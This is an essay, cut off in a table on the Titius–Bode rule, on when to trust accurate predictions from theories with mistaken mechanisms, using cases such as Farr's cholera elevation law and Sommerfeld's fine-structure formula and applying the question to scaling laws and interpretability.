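# When to trust accurate predictions from theories with mistaken mechanisms: philosophy of science, interpretability and scaling laws

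## The question, and how theories of neural networks make predictions

A scientific theory can predict correctly and still be wrong about why things happen. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe predicted the positions of the planets for centuries. Philosophers of science discuss this problem in the debate over scientific realism, the view that a theory's success is good evidence that it is at least roughly true. The problem is also practical because people sometimes must decide whether to rely on a prediction after the explanation behind it has been refuted.

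This question comes up in two areas of research on artificial neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems. Scaling laws are formulas that forecast how well a network will perform from its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Mechanistic interpretability explains what a network does by the computations inside it. Both produce predictions, and researchers in both areas disagree about the underlying explanation.

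### The elevation law

Cholera killed more than 53,000 people in England in 1849. William Farr, who ran the statistics at the General Register Office in London, noticed that in the capital the deaths fell as the ground rose. According to Eyler (2001), in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, Farr grouped the London districts by their mean height above the high-water mark of the Thames and found a formula for the pattern:

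C = C′ × (e′ + a) / (e + a)

Here C and C′ are the deaths per 10,000 people in two districts, e and e′ are their elevations in feet, and a is a constant, 12.8. Using the observed rate of 102 at ten feet, the formula gives 102 × 22.8 / 102.8, or about 22.6, at ninety feet, where the observed rate was 22. The fit was poorer in places, such as at thirty feet, where Farr calculated 53 and observed 65. But it was good enough to impress his colleagues, and the medical officer of health for Liverpool soon wrote that the law held in his city too.

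Farr explained the link between height and death with the miasma theory of disease, which held that decaying organic matter gives off poisonous particles and that people fall ill by breathing them. The filthy banks of a tidal river would produce the most particles, which would thin out as they rose. Tulodziecki (2016), in *Structural realism beyond physics*, argues that the link followed from the theory, since deaths must fall with height if they depend on the poison and the poison weakens with height. The theory supplied at least the direction of the effect, while the constant came from the London figures.

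The explanation was wrong, because cholera comes from a bacterium that people swallow, mostly in water contaminated with sewage. John Snow, a London doctor, had argued since 1849 that patients swallowed the poison, and during the epidemic of 1866 Farr's own analysis pointed to the water supplied by a single company in East London. Farr came to accept almost all of Snow's account, but he kept the elevation law. Eyler finds adapted versions of it in Farr's reports on both later epidemics.

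An official in 1866 who accepts the new account has to decide where to send doctors when cholera next arrives. Should the official act on the elevation law, which predicts that the lowest districts will suffer most? Farr (1852), in his *Report on the Mortality of Cholera in England*, hoped to reduce the severity of the next epidemic by remedying the conditions that made the disease deadly, "whatever may be the immediate cause of cholera". Snow (1855), in *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera*, called the law a "remarkable coincidence" and attributed it to the dirtier water of the low districts.

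Snow's diagnosis may be incomplete. Bingham, Verlander and Cheal (2004), in *John Snow, William Farr and the 1849 outbreak of cholera*, reanalysed Farr's figures for 38 London districts with logistic regression, a method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. They found that elevation, water supply and the poor rate each had an independent effect, though they argue that water supply most deserved further study because of the size of its effect. So elevation may have carried some information that the water records did not. However, 38 districts is a small sample, and one entry for a whole district is a crude measure of what its people drank.

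### Mistakes, simplifications and bare regularities

Here, a theory's mechanism means the parts and causal steps that the theory says produce the phenomenon. A mechanism is mistaken when something central to it does not exist, or exists but does not produce the phenomenon. Farr's mechanism was mistaken because rising particles of decayed matter do not produce cholera.

A deliberate simplification is different, because it comes with some idea of the error it introduces. Farr gave each district a single mean elevation, although streets run up and down. This was false too, but anyone could see how it was false and check whether it mattered. Farr did something close to that when he repeated the comparison for smaller sub-districts. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a version of this in neural network research, called causal abstraction, in which a coarse causal model can be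 a faithful simplification of the detailed one.

A bare regularity has no mechanism. Without the miasma, for example, Farr's formula still summarizes how deaths vary with height. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that philosophers contrast mechanistic models with merely descriptive ones, which make no attempt to capture causal structure. A descriptive model has no mechanism to refute, but it also gives no indication of where the pattern will stop.

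People confuse mistaken mechanisms, bare regularities and simplifications partly because the same equation can be used in all three ways. Farr originally explained his formula by miasma, which was a mistaken mechanism. Someone who drops miasma without replacing it is using a bare regularity. Someone who knows that water spreads cholera, and uses height as a rough stand-in for water quality, is simplifying. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but only the person who knows about the water has a reason to check the pipes before trusting the answer.

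### Four uses of a prediction

Whether the official should rely on the law also depends on what the prediction is for. The safest use is to predict more cases like those already tested. The London sub-districts were such cases, and Tulodziecki reports that Farr found they confirmed his law. Even this use can fail. Brixton stood 56 feet above high water, where Farr's formula gives about 34 deaths per 10,000, but Snow records 55. Many districts north of the Thames, at less than half that height, had less than a third of Brixton's mortality. Snow's explanation was that they drank different water. Which cases count as alike depends on the true cause, which someone with a mistaken theory does not know.

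Extrapolation, which applies a theory at a larger value of the same variable than anyone has tested, is riskier. Hampstead stood at about 350 feet, while the other London districts reached only about 100. Starting from the rate at ten feet, the formula gives 6.4 deaths per 10,000 for Hampstead, and Farr counted 7. This is close, although Farr already had the Hampstead figure when he published. The formula worked because the real causes of cholera kept weakening with height, which nothing in the formula guaranteed.

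Predictions are less reliable when the recipe or environment changes, because the change may break the link between the variable in the formula and the real cause. In July 1853, Newcastle's water company ran short of spring water and began to mix in water from the Tyne, drawn from a stretch where the tide carried the town's sewage upstream. Cholera then killed 1,533 of the town's roughly 86,000 people in nine weeks. In 1849, when the town used spring water, it had killed 295. Newcastle rises from about five feet above high water to nearly 300, and by Snow's account the 1853 outbreak struck high and low districts alike. Snow chose examples that suited him, and Eyler remarks on how little negative evidence troubled him, but a law that predicted cholera deaths from elevation would have done poorly in Newcastle that autumn.

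The most demanding use is intervention, which means changing part of a system to change the result. Williams and colleagues count support for intervention as a main virtue of knowing a mechanism, since the mechanism shows what to alter. In 1849 the people of the Water Lanes in York drew their water from the river near the mouth of a sewer, and between twenty and thirty of them died of cholera. The waterworks gave them a clean supply, and the cholera nearly ceased. When that supply was withdrawn, people went back to the river, and eight more died in the first days of September. The disease stopped for good after the clean supply was restored. Snow heard the story from a friend, but bad air does not easily explain why the outbreak followed changes in the water supply.

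An intervention can fail when it doesn't address the cause, as happened in Hull. The town was much better drained in 1849 than in 1832, which should have saved lives according to the miasma theory, but cholera deaths rose from 300 to 1,834. By 1849 the town also had a more plentiful water supply, which came from a river that carried its sewage.

The order of risk is a rule of thumb, because a modest intervention on a well-understood part can be safer than an extrapolation far beyond the data.

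### Neural networks and scaling laws

A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes a result to the next layer. The strengths of the connections between units are adjustable numbers called parameters, and a large language model has billions or more. Width is the number of units in a layer.

Training sets the network's parameters automatically. It starts with random values, then repeatedly feeds the network some data, measures how wrong the output is, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The measure of error is called the loss. A language model predicts the next word or fragment of a word, and its loss is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. Better predictions therefore have a lower loss. For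 example, −ln p is 2.30 when p is 0.1 and 1.61 when p is 0.2.

The learning rate sets the size of each shift. Training is slow if the rate is too small, and if it is too large, the parameters overshoot and the loss can rise sharply. The best rate may change as the network gets wider, so a rate that engineers chose on a small network to save compute may fail on a wider one. Compute is the total arithmetic that training requires, and it grows with the size of the network and the quantity of data.

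A scaling law relates the loss to size, data or compute, usually by a power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. In terms of compute C a typical form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes, and the rest is the reducible loss. A and the exponent α are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs. (Farr's formula is a power law too, in the quantity e + 12.8, with an exponent of −1.)

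Suppose α is 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A network with a loss of 2.7, of which 1.7 is irreducible, would drop to roughly 2.59. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20 times the compute, about a millionfold increase. People care about the exact exponent because returns are this slow. If the true value were 0.045, the predicted reducible loss would be about 1 per cent too low after a tenfold increase in compute and nearly 7 per cent too low after a millionfold one. A test over a small range of compute can therefore miss an error that becomes noticeable over a much larger range.

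A scaling law describes a regularity without explaining it, although theorists have proposed mechanisms for it. Researchers usually fit the curve to cheap, small training runs and extrapolate to an expensive, large one, as they have done for language models. Predicting another run of a size already tested is less demanding. If the mixture of training data or the network design changes, the old constants may no longer apply.

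### What interpretability predicts

Training gives a neural network abilities without anyone having to know how they work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. On that definition, knowing a mechanism is valuable largely because it helps predict what the network will do.

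In one account, interpretability researchers divide a neural network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test those hypotheses. Dividing the network is hard because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, often as directions in its internal activity rather than as single units. A circuit is a group of parts that together carry out a particular computation.

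The induction head is a standard example. Given the sequence ABABA, a language model can predict B. As Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the explanation, certain attention heads (components that pull in information from earlier positions in the text) look for a previous A, working with other heads that attend to what followed it. This explanation leads to three kinds of prediction. If researchers remove those heads, the model should get worse at continuing repeated patterns. If they give it a repeated string of nonsense that it has never seen, it should still continue the pattern. And if the mechanism is a general solution to a common problem, other language models should contain similar heads. The first prediction is about an intervention, the most demanding of the four uses. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the induction head is only one link in the causal chain, since it doesn't explain how the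 model recognises a repeating pattern.

Good predictions can mislead researchers about neural networks, as they did in London. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A researcher who believed such a model recognised the shape of a fish would predict its answers very well on anglers' photographs, but could be badly wrong about one of a fish in open water. Williams and colleagues observe that many different procedures can produce the same outputs, so researchers cannot infer how a model does a task from its success at it.

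### Four answers

Philosophers of science have developed four views, and each implies different advice for the official of 1866. The first is to trust only the parts of a theory that produced its successful predictions. The second is to judge a theory by its record of prediction, without asking whether its mechanism is true. The third is to trust a research programme, a series of theories with a shared core, for as long as it keeps predicting new facts instead of merely being revised to accommodate failures. The fourth is to trust a prediction only where there is reason to think that the error in the mechanism doesn't affect the result.

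## First view: trust the parts of the theory that produced the success

This view grew out of an argument for scientific realism. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, wrote in 1975 that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", and philosophers call the thought behind his sentence the no-miracles argument. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, set it out in steps before attacking it. In slightly plainer words than his, they are:

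1. If scientific theories are approximately true, they will usually succeed.
2. If the things those theories describe exist, the theories will usually succeed.
3. Scientific theories do succeed.
4. So, probably, the theories are approximately true and the things they describe exist.

The argument is that truth explains a theory's success better than anything else does. The conclusion doesn't follow strictly, since something else might still explain the success. Fahrbach, in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, illustrates the argument with the germ theory of disease. If infections had behaved on many occasions as though microbes caused them, while the real cause was something else, the theory's success would be astonishing. He takes "miracle" to be a vivid word for something very improbable, so one or two exceptions wouldn't refute the argument, but many would.

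### Laudan's list

Larry Laudan thought that many theories had once been successful and well confirmed even though their central objects, as far as anyone can now tell, do not exist. He named twelve, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, the universal flood of early geology, phlogiston (a substance that chemists thought burning bodies gave off), caloric (heat as a fluid), the vital forces of physiology, and the ether (the medium in which physicists thought light travelled). Farr's miasma would fit on this list. Laudan argued that a theory can hardly be close to the truth if the main thing it describes doesn't exist.

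Laudan also argued that theories about real things have often failed, even as theories about unreal things have often worked. Atoms exist, but the atomic theory of eighteenth-century chemists did so badly that most of them abandoned it. The theory of continental drift was unsuccessful for some thirty years before geologists revised it and it became widely accepted. Psillos, who defends realism, calls Laudan's argument "simple but powerful".

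### Which successes count, and what they support

Realists responded by setting a stricter standard for success and drawing a weaker conclusion from it. Laudan had counted a theory as successful if it had worked well in a broad sense, which included explaining things people already knew. Realists now require novel predictions, meaning predictions of things that nobody used to build the theory, even if they were already known. According to Vickers in *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism*, most of Laudan's twelve theories fail this standard. He then assembles twenty cases of his own in which a theory that scientists later rejected, or a plainly false assumption, led to a novel prediction.

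Even a novel prediction can succeed by luck. In 1950 the writer Immanuel Velikovsky correctly predicted that the surface of Venus would be hot, when most scientists expected it to be cold because its clouds reflect so much sunlight. He based this on a theory, drawn from old myths, that Jupiter threw Venus out as a comet that nearly struck the earth a few thousand years ago. Vickers points out that any temperature above about 50°C would have counted as hot, so a wild theory had a fair chance of success. He concludes that a successful prediction should give us more confidence the more closely it matches the measurements and the less easily luck could have produced it.

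This leaves open how much success is enough. Fahrbach sets the threshold at the level that today's best theories have reached. A realist in 1900 could have done the same for the theories of 1900, and would have been wrong about many of them. Fahrbach replies that the evidence has grown so much in recent decades that the comparison no longer holds, but this requires assuming that theories stop failing at roughly the present level of success.

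The other half of the response is to divide the theory up and hold that a successful prediction supports only the working posits, meaning the assumptions needed to derive it. Stathis Psillos proposed a test, quoted by Vickers, in which an assumption is indispensable if the theory's other assumptions cannot yield the prediction without it and no other available assumption could replace it. Vickers adds that an assumption may contain a weaker one that is enough to derive the prediction. For example, "the passengers are 50 kg too heavy" contains "the passengers are too heavy", which may be enough to predict that a boat will sink.

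Some false beliefs were never part of the derivation. Chester Moor Hall, around 1730, and John Dollond, in the 1750s, built telescope lenses free of coloured fringes by joining two kinds of glass that bend light differently. They took the idea from the human eye, which they thought removed the fringes by passing light through two different media. The eye doesn't remove them, and the brain corrects the image afterwards. The mistake did no harm because the lens makers based their design on how glass bends light, not on how the eye does. On Vickers's reading, the belief about the eye inspired the lens, but the lens's success doesn't support the belief.

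Laudan anticipated this retreat. Realists want to believe in the deepest parts of a theory, such as its unobservable particles and fields. He argued that if a test supports only some parts of a theory, the theory could be highly successful while its deepest claims remained untested. He was right, but this problem matters less to someone who only wants to know which predictions to keep.

### Fresnel and the ether

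Realists' favorite case is Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, from around 1820. Fresnel thought light was a vibration in the ether, which he came to treat as an elastic solid filling all space. No such solid exists, but his theory had two striking successes.

Siméon Poisson, who rejected the wave theory of light, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Every point on the disc's edge is the same distance from the centre of the shadow, so waves passing the edge arrive there in step and reinforce one another. Poisson thought this absurd, but François Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

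The other was a set of equations for how much light a surface such as glass reflects. Suppose that light strikes the glass at an angle i from the perpendicular and continues inside it at an angle r. The height of the reflected wave, as a fraction of the incoming one, is then

−sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)  or  tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

depending on whether the light vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, or within that plane. (Conventions for the signs differ.) Brightness goes with the square of the height. For ordinary glass and light arriving at 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees, and the equations give reflections of about 9 per cent and a little under 1 per cent.

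James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, from the 1860s, leads to the same two equations. In his theory, electric and magnetic fields vibrate, and the "height" of the wave is the strength of the electric field. Maxwell also believed in an ether, which physicists gave up only in the following century. In 1989, John Worrall based a position called structural realism on this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* entry quotes his reasoning that more than the correct observations carried over from Fresnel to Maxwell, because the form of the theory survived too, but the mechanism did not. Worrall therefore advises believing a successful theory's mathematical structure and suspending judgement on what the structure is made of.

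Stemeroff (2022) mentions the worry that keeping the structure may be only "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice", since physicists keep equations that are useful. In Fresnel's case, though, some of the physical assumptions behind his predictions survived along with the mathematics. The bright spot needs only the assumption that light adds up as waves do, whatever the waves are in. The reflection equations need more, and Fresnel obtained them from conservation of energy and assumptions about how the ether moves at the surface of the glass. Maxwell's theory also conserves energy, and it has its own conditions on how the fields match at the surface. Both theories therefore rely on a recognisable assumption that is weaker than assuming an ether, as the first view predicts.

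### Sommerfeld's formula

The hardest case for this view comes from atomic physics. Hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, which appear as separate lines in a spectroscope. In 1913, Niels Bohr explained the main lines by supposing that the electron can occupy only certain orbits around the nucleus. A better spectroscope shows that some of these lines are two or more lines very close together. Physicists call this the fine structure, and Arnold Sommerfeld derived a formula for it in 1916.

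Sommerfeld let the orbits be ellipses, and admitted only those that met two conditions:

∮ p_φ dφ = n_φ h  and  ∮ p_r dr = n_r h

Here p_φ is the electron's angular momentum around the nucleus, p_r is its momentum towards or away from the nucleus, h is Planck's constant, and n_φ and n_r are whole numbers called quantum numbers. Each integral adds up one of these momenta over a complete cycle of the motion. The conditions allow only ellipses of certain sizes and shapes.

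In Newton's mechanics this makes no difference to the spectrum, because the energy of an orbit depends on the ellipse's length, not its width. The energy then depends only on the sum n = n_r + n_φ. When n is 2, for example, the electron can move in a circle (n_φ = 2, n_r = 0) or an ellipse (n_φ = 1, n_r = 1) with the same energy.

Sommerfeld then applied special relativity. An electron in an ellipse speeds up as it swings close to the nucleus, and its mass increases with its speed. As a result the ellipse no longer quite closes. It turns a little with each lap, a motion called precession, so that the electron traces out a rosette. Now the energy depends slightly on the shape of the orbit as well, and Sommerfeld's formula gives it exactly:

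E = m₀c² × [1 + α²Z² / (n_r + √(n_φ² − α²Z²))²]^(−1/2)

E is the electron's energy, including its rest energy m₀c², where m₀ is its rest mass and c is the speed of light. Z is the number of protons in the nucleus, which is 1 for hydrogen. The fine-structure constant α is about 1/137 and measures the strength of the electric force. When the electron drops to a lower energy, the atom emits light whose frequency is the energy difference divided by Planck's constant h.

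The splitting is easier to see in an approximate version, which leaves out the rest energy:

E ≈ −(RhcZ²/n²) × [1 + (α²Z²/n²) × (n/n_φ − 3/4)]

R is the Rydberg constant, which sets the scale of the spectrum. The part before the square brackets is Bohr's result, and the α² term is the relativistic correction. For hydrogen with n = 2, the circle and the ellipse now differ in energy by a fraction α²/4, or about one part in 75,000.

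This prediction was only partly novel. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had noticed the fine structure in 1887, and Vickers (2012), in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, accepts that Sommerfeld probably had it in mind when he added a second quantum number. The existence of extra lines was therefore partly accommodated rather than predicted. But Sommerfeld did not construct the theory to fit the spacing of the lines, and some of the lines were new. Einstein called the theory a revelation, and Friedrich Paschen, who measured the lines, wrote to Sommerfeld in 1916 that his results "agree everywhere most beautifully with your fine structures".

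The agreement was not quite as good as this suggests. The formula gives the energies, but predicting the spectrum also requires rules for which drops in energy occur and how bright the resulting lines are. In *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, Vickers (2018) cites the historian Helge Kragh and counts six versions of the theory between 1916 and 1926 that differed only in these rules. None of them fitted perfectly, but most physicists were satisfied.

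In 1928 Paul Dirac published a quantum theory of the electron that obeyed special relativity. It has no orbits. Physicists solve an equation for a wave with four components, and the allowed energies come out in exactly Sommerfeld's formula. Only the quantum numbers mean something different. In place of n_φ stands j + ½, where j is the electron's total angular momentum, which combines its motion around the nucleus with its spin, an angular momentum that the electron has of its own. Because j takes the values ½, 1½, 2½ and so on, j + ½ runs through 1, 2, 3, just as n_φ did. And n_r, which had described an orbit's movement in and out, is now simply n minus (j + ½). (The formula is not the last word. In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford measured a further tiny splitting that neither theory predicts.)

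### Did Sommerfeld just get lucky?

So a theory about precessing orbits, which do not exist, produced the same formula as a theory about waves and spin. The physicist Ralph Kronig called this "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics". In *Sommerfeld's Miracle*, Vickers compares it to predicting the next solar eclipse perfectly from a completely false model of how the sun, moon and earth interact.

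Many physicists think that two errors cancelled, and Stefan Keppeler worked out how. Sommerfeld ignored the electron's wave nature, which should have added a half to his quantum numbers, and he ignored spin, which adds or subtracts another half. The two halves combine to a whole number, so leaving both out did no harm. If he had included the wave correction but not spin, the angular numbers for n = 2 would have been ½ and 1½ instead of 1 and 2, and the approximate formula would have made the gap between the two energies 8/3 times as wide.

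In 2012 Vickers thought that realists almost certainly could not explain the case. If the true parts of Sommerfeld's theory were enough to derive the formula, then the formula would also follow without spin in the modern theory, which contains those parts too. But in the modern theory spin causes the fine structure, and Sommerfeld's electron had nothing like spin. His derivation must therefore have depended on something false. Vickers argued that realists can't escape this by pointing out that spin emerges from Dirac's equation without anyone putting it in, because spin doesn't follow from relativity alone.

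By 2018 Vickers had changed his mind. He began with the version of the theory without relativity, and repeated the derivation of the main energies with the missing half put back into the quantum conditions. The energies were unchanged, because the half only changes how n is counted, so no second error was needed to cancel its omission. The classical mechanics was also harmless. If one lets Planck's constant shrink to zero in the quantum equation, a term disappears and a classical equation remains, but the energies stay the same. Vickers calls the lost term idle structure, and notes that Sommerfeld's formula also survives when one removes the corresponding structure from Dirac's theory.

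For spin, Vickers relies on the physicist Lawrence Biedenharn, who compared the two derivations in 1983. Sommerfeld had removed the precession by using a rotating frame, in which the ellipse closes again. Biedenharn found a matching step in the solution of Dirac's equation. It removes the spin in the same way, and in the classical limit it becomes Sommerfeld's step. Precession therefore plays the same role in Sommerfeld's theory as spin does in Dirac's. Vickers argues that their effects had to agree, because each inevitably followed from making the theory relativistic. He adds that realists need not believe that spin is a basic property of electrons, because at least one interpretation of quantum mechanics does without it.

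The reply does explain the success of the theory before relativity. Vickers changed the false assumptions one at a time and showed that the answer did not change, which is a very good explanation of a result that looked lucky.

For the fine structure, by contrast, the missing half does matter. Vickers replies that nobody can take spin out of Dirac's full theory to see what it contributes, and that Keppeler could do so only in a halfway theory between classical and quantum mechanics, where "spin" means something else. But Vickers himself uses that theory to show that the structure Sommerfeld lacked is idle, so he can't easily accept one of its results and reject the other. Relativity alone doesn't make the effects agree either. Erwin Schrödinger's first attempt at a relativistic wave equation, in 1925, had no spin, and it makes the gap 8/3 times as wide as it should be. Vickers says that this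 equation did not make quantum mechanics relativistic in the proper way. He may be right, but then the agreement comes from the particular form of Dirac's equation, which Sommerfeld had no reason to expect.

Biedenharn's comparison is good evidence that the match between the two theories is not a numerical accident. But I think it redescribes the fine-structure success more than it explains it. It shows that Sommerfeld's theory shared a structure with Dirac's, but not why a physicist who pictured electrons as tiny planets should have found that structure. Vickers conceded in *Sommerfeld's Miracle* that this would remain a kind of miracle, though he thinks a realist can accept it as long as realism doesn't require belief in anything radically false. In a note to his 2018 paper, he also admits that the paper gives no positive account of what the realist should have believed.

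One such case doesn't refute realism if Fahrbach is right that the no-miracles argument can tolerate an exception or two. But it shows that even an exact, novel, quantitative success can come from a theory whose mechanism doesn't exist. The success was also narrow, since the same approach struggled with ordinary helium, which has two electrons, and with hydrogen in a magnetic field.

### Can anyone find the working parts in advance?

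Kyle Stanford, an American philosopher of science, raised the most damaging objection to this view. Realists say that the ether played no part in Fresnel's success, but they know this because they can compare his theory with Maxwell's and its successors, which people at the time could not do. Laudan notes that Maxwell himself thought the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy. Stanford argues that scientists of the period would have found it unintelligible to accept the waves and deny the medium. If the working parts of a theory can be identified only once its successor arrives, realists can't tell anyone what to believe now. Stanford (2003) therefore calls the successes of Psillos, Worrall and other realists Pyrrhic victories.

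Vickers has tried to meet the objection with a method that doesn't depend on a later theory. He starts with an impressive novel prediction and works backwards through its derivation, keeping only as much of each assumption as the next line requires. The prediction supports whatever is left at the end.

He admits that the recipe doesn't work as it stands. Any assumption P implies the weaker claim that things behave as if P, and this is always enough to derive the prediction. The recipe would then strip every theory down to "things behave as if the theory were true", which is no use to a realist. He suggests ruling out such claims because any explanatory power they have comes from P. Even so, it's unclear where the stripping should stop, and it might leave only equations with little interpretation.

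Vickers then settles for identifying some of the idle parts. If a scientist can change an assumption without changing the prediction, the prediction's success doesn't particularly support that version of the assumption. Vickers develops this test using Gustav Kirchhoff's theory of diffraction. It also applies to Sommerfeld's conditions, since a physicist in 1915 could have added the half and seen that the main energies stayed the same. The test is useful because it requires only the existing theory. It only partly answers Stanford, though, because it can show that a particular assumption isn't needed but not that the rest of the theory is true. In Sommerfeld's case, it would have left the orbits in place. Vickers acknowledges this, saying that in 1916 even the orbits deserved somewhat more belief after the formula succeeded, though much less than the mathematics did.

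### What to keep when the mechanism goes

This view gives a fairly definite rule for what to do when a theory's mechanism turns out to be wrong. The researcher writes down how the successful predictions followed from the theory's assumptions and removes the mechanism. They then look for a weaker assumption that the mechanism implied, that the new evidence doesn't contradict, and that still yields the predictions. They keep the predictions that need only this weaker assumption and stop relying on the others.

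The official of 1866 can do this without much trouble. Removing the miasma leaves the assumption that whatever causes cholera is stronger on low ground. This is enough to predict that the lowest districts of London will suffer most, and Snow's account supports the assumption, since those districts had dirtier water. So the official should send doctors there. But the assumption gives no reason to think that clearing the air of bad smells will save lives, or that a town's streets on high ground will stay safe after its water company starts pumping from a polluted river.

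The rule works well here because the official already knows the true cause. When the true cause is still unknown, the rule can be far too cautious. A physicist who rejected electron orbits in 1925 and removed them from Sommerfeld's derivation could no longer have derived the formula. Under the rule, the physicist would have had to stop relying on it, three years before Dirac derived it again.

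## Second view: trust the record and leave the mechanism aside

On the second view, a theory is a tool for making predictions, and people should trust it as far as its past predictions have succeeded, whatever they think of its mechanism. Philosophers call this instrumentalism. In 1925, a physicist could have kept using Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen because it worked, without believing in electron orbits. The same physicist would have had good reason not to use the theory for ordinary helium, where its predictions had been poor.

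Astronomers used Ptolemy's methods for some fourteen centuries to work out where the planets would appear, although the mechanism behind them was false. In the second century, Ptolemy modelled each planet as moving on a small circle whose centre moved around a stationary earth on a larger one. Planets don't move like this, but a planet's path as seen from the earth combines its own motion around the sun with the earth's, and two circles can reproduce that combination quite well.

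That record did not justify trusting him on everything. His model of the moon predicted its direction fairly accurately, but it also put the moon almost twice as close at some times as at others. The moon would then have looked nearly twice as wide at some times as at others, and anyone could see that it didn't.

### Accepting a theory without believing it

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave this attitude its most influential modern defence in *The Scientific Image* (1980), where he called his position constructive empiricism. *Constructive Empiricism* (2023), a critical chapter on his work, quotes his claim that accepting a theory "involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate". A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true, including things nobody has observed yet.

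Van Fraassen thinks a theory of atoms is about atoms and may be true, but that a scientist can accept it without believing what it says about atoms. Some earlier instrumentalists had argued instead that talk of atoms was only shorthand for talk of observations. For van Fraassen, accepting a theory still commits the scientist to working with it. Park (2020), in *Formulational vs. Epistemological Debates Concerning Scientific Realism*, quotes him describing this as a commitment to "confront any future phenomena by means of the conceptual resources of this theory".

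Van Fraassen calls something "observable" only if people can perceive it without instruments, so he withholds belief even from bacteria seen through a microscope. Critics call this line arbitrary. Grover Maxwell had already pointed out that there is a continuous series from looking through a windowpane to looking through a powerful microscope, with spectacles and binoculars in between. The dispute matters little to an official worried about cholera deaths, which are observable on anyone's definition.

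Van Fraassen also replied to the no-miracles argument, by comparing science to natural selection. A Darwinian would explain why a mouse runs from a cat by saying that animals which failed to cope with their enemies have died out, rather than that the mouse correctly perceives the cat as its enemy. In the same way, scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no miracle that the remaining ones succeed. Park quotes him as saying that the surviving theories are "the ones which in fact latched on to actual regularities in nature".

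Peter Lipton answered with the example of a club that admits only people with red hair. The rule explains why all the members have red hair, but not why any particular member does. Psillos argued similarly that selection doesn't explain why a given theory succeeds or why it should keep succeeding, whereas approximate truth would explain both.

Someone relying on a prediction needs to know whether the theory will keep working. It probably will if it captures a real regularity. But scientists who select theories by past success can't distinguish such a theory from one that matched the tested cases by luck.

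Van Fraassen's position also leaves a practical gap. *Constructive Empiricism* objects that he gives no guide to which theories deserve acceptance, as if the choice were just voluntary. The choice matters because accepting a theory, in his sense, means believing all its predictions about observable things. Someone who accepted the elevation law for every town would have had to believe its predictions for Newcastle as well as for London.

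### Friedman on false assumptions

Milton Friedman, an American economist, proposed a standard in an essay of 1953. Critics had complained that economics assumed businessmen to be calculating costs and revenues in ways that no real businessman does. Friedman replied that the test of a theory is whether it correctly predicts the class of phenomena it was designed to explain. He even held that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", because an important theory explains a lot with a little and so has to leave almost everything out. (He added that the converse doesn't hold, so bad assumptions don't make a good theory.)

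His best argument concerns a falling ball. In a vacuum, a body falls a distance

s = ½ × g × t²

in t seconds, where g is about 32 feet per second per second. The air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch. Is that close enough to zero for the formula to apply? Friedman thought the question made no sense by itself. For a compact ball dropped from a roof, 15 is close enough, because the formula gives very nearly the right time. For a feather it isn't.

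If someone drops the ball from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, the formula predicts that it will fall the first 10,000 feet in 25 seconds and be travelling at 800 feet per second by then. The real ball takes noticeably longer because air resistance limits its speed. Yet the air is thinner up there than at street level, so the assumption of a vacuum is closer to the truth where the formula does worse. Someone who judged the formula by how realistic that assumption is would therefore trust it in the wrong place.

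Friedman's other examples are theories in which things behave "as if" something false were true. The leaves on a tree grow as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as possible. An expert billiard player makes shots as if he could solve the equations of motion in his head. Friedman argued that firms behave as if they knew all their costs and the demand for their products and were maximising their expected returns.

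These examples differ from the falling ball because the vacuum is a simplification, while a leaf that plans its position would be a mistaken mechanism if anyone believed in it. Friedman also explains why each as-if theory should work. Leaves grow better where there is more sun, a player who couldn't make the right shots wouldn't be an expert, and firms that stray too far from maximising returns tend to go out of business. His confidence therefore comes partly from these more believable mechanisms and only partly from the record.

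Friedman answers that he prefers the ordinary account of how leaves grow to the one about planning because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived tests on many other phenomena, not because its assumptions are more realistic. On this reading, a mechanism is valuable because it lets people use evidence from other phenomena. This position is sensible, but it gives mechanisms a larger role than Friedman's slogans suggest.

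### The Titius–Bode rule

A rule about the distances of the planets makes a good test of how much a record can support, because it had almost no mechanism at all. Johann Daniel Titius, a professor at Wittenberg, published it in 1766 as a footnote to a book he was translating, and the astronomer Johann Bode copied it into a textbook in 1772. With the earth's distance from the sun as the unit, the rule is

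a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2^n

where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the earth, 2 for Mars and so on. Mercury gets 0.4 alone.

| Body | n | Rule | Measured | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | none | 0.4 | 0.39 | +3% |
| Venus | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 | −3% |
| Earth | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mars | 2 | 1.6 | 1.52 | +5% |
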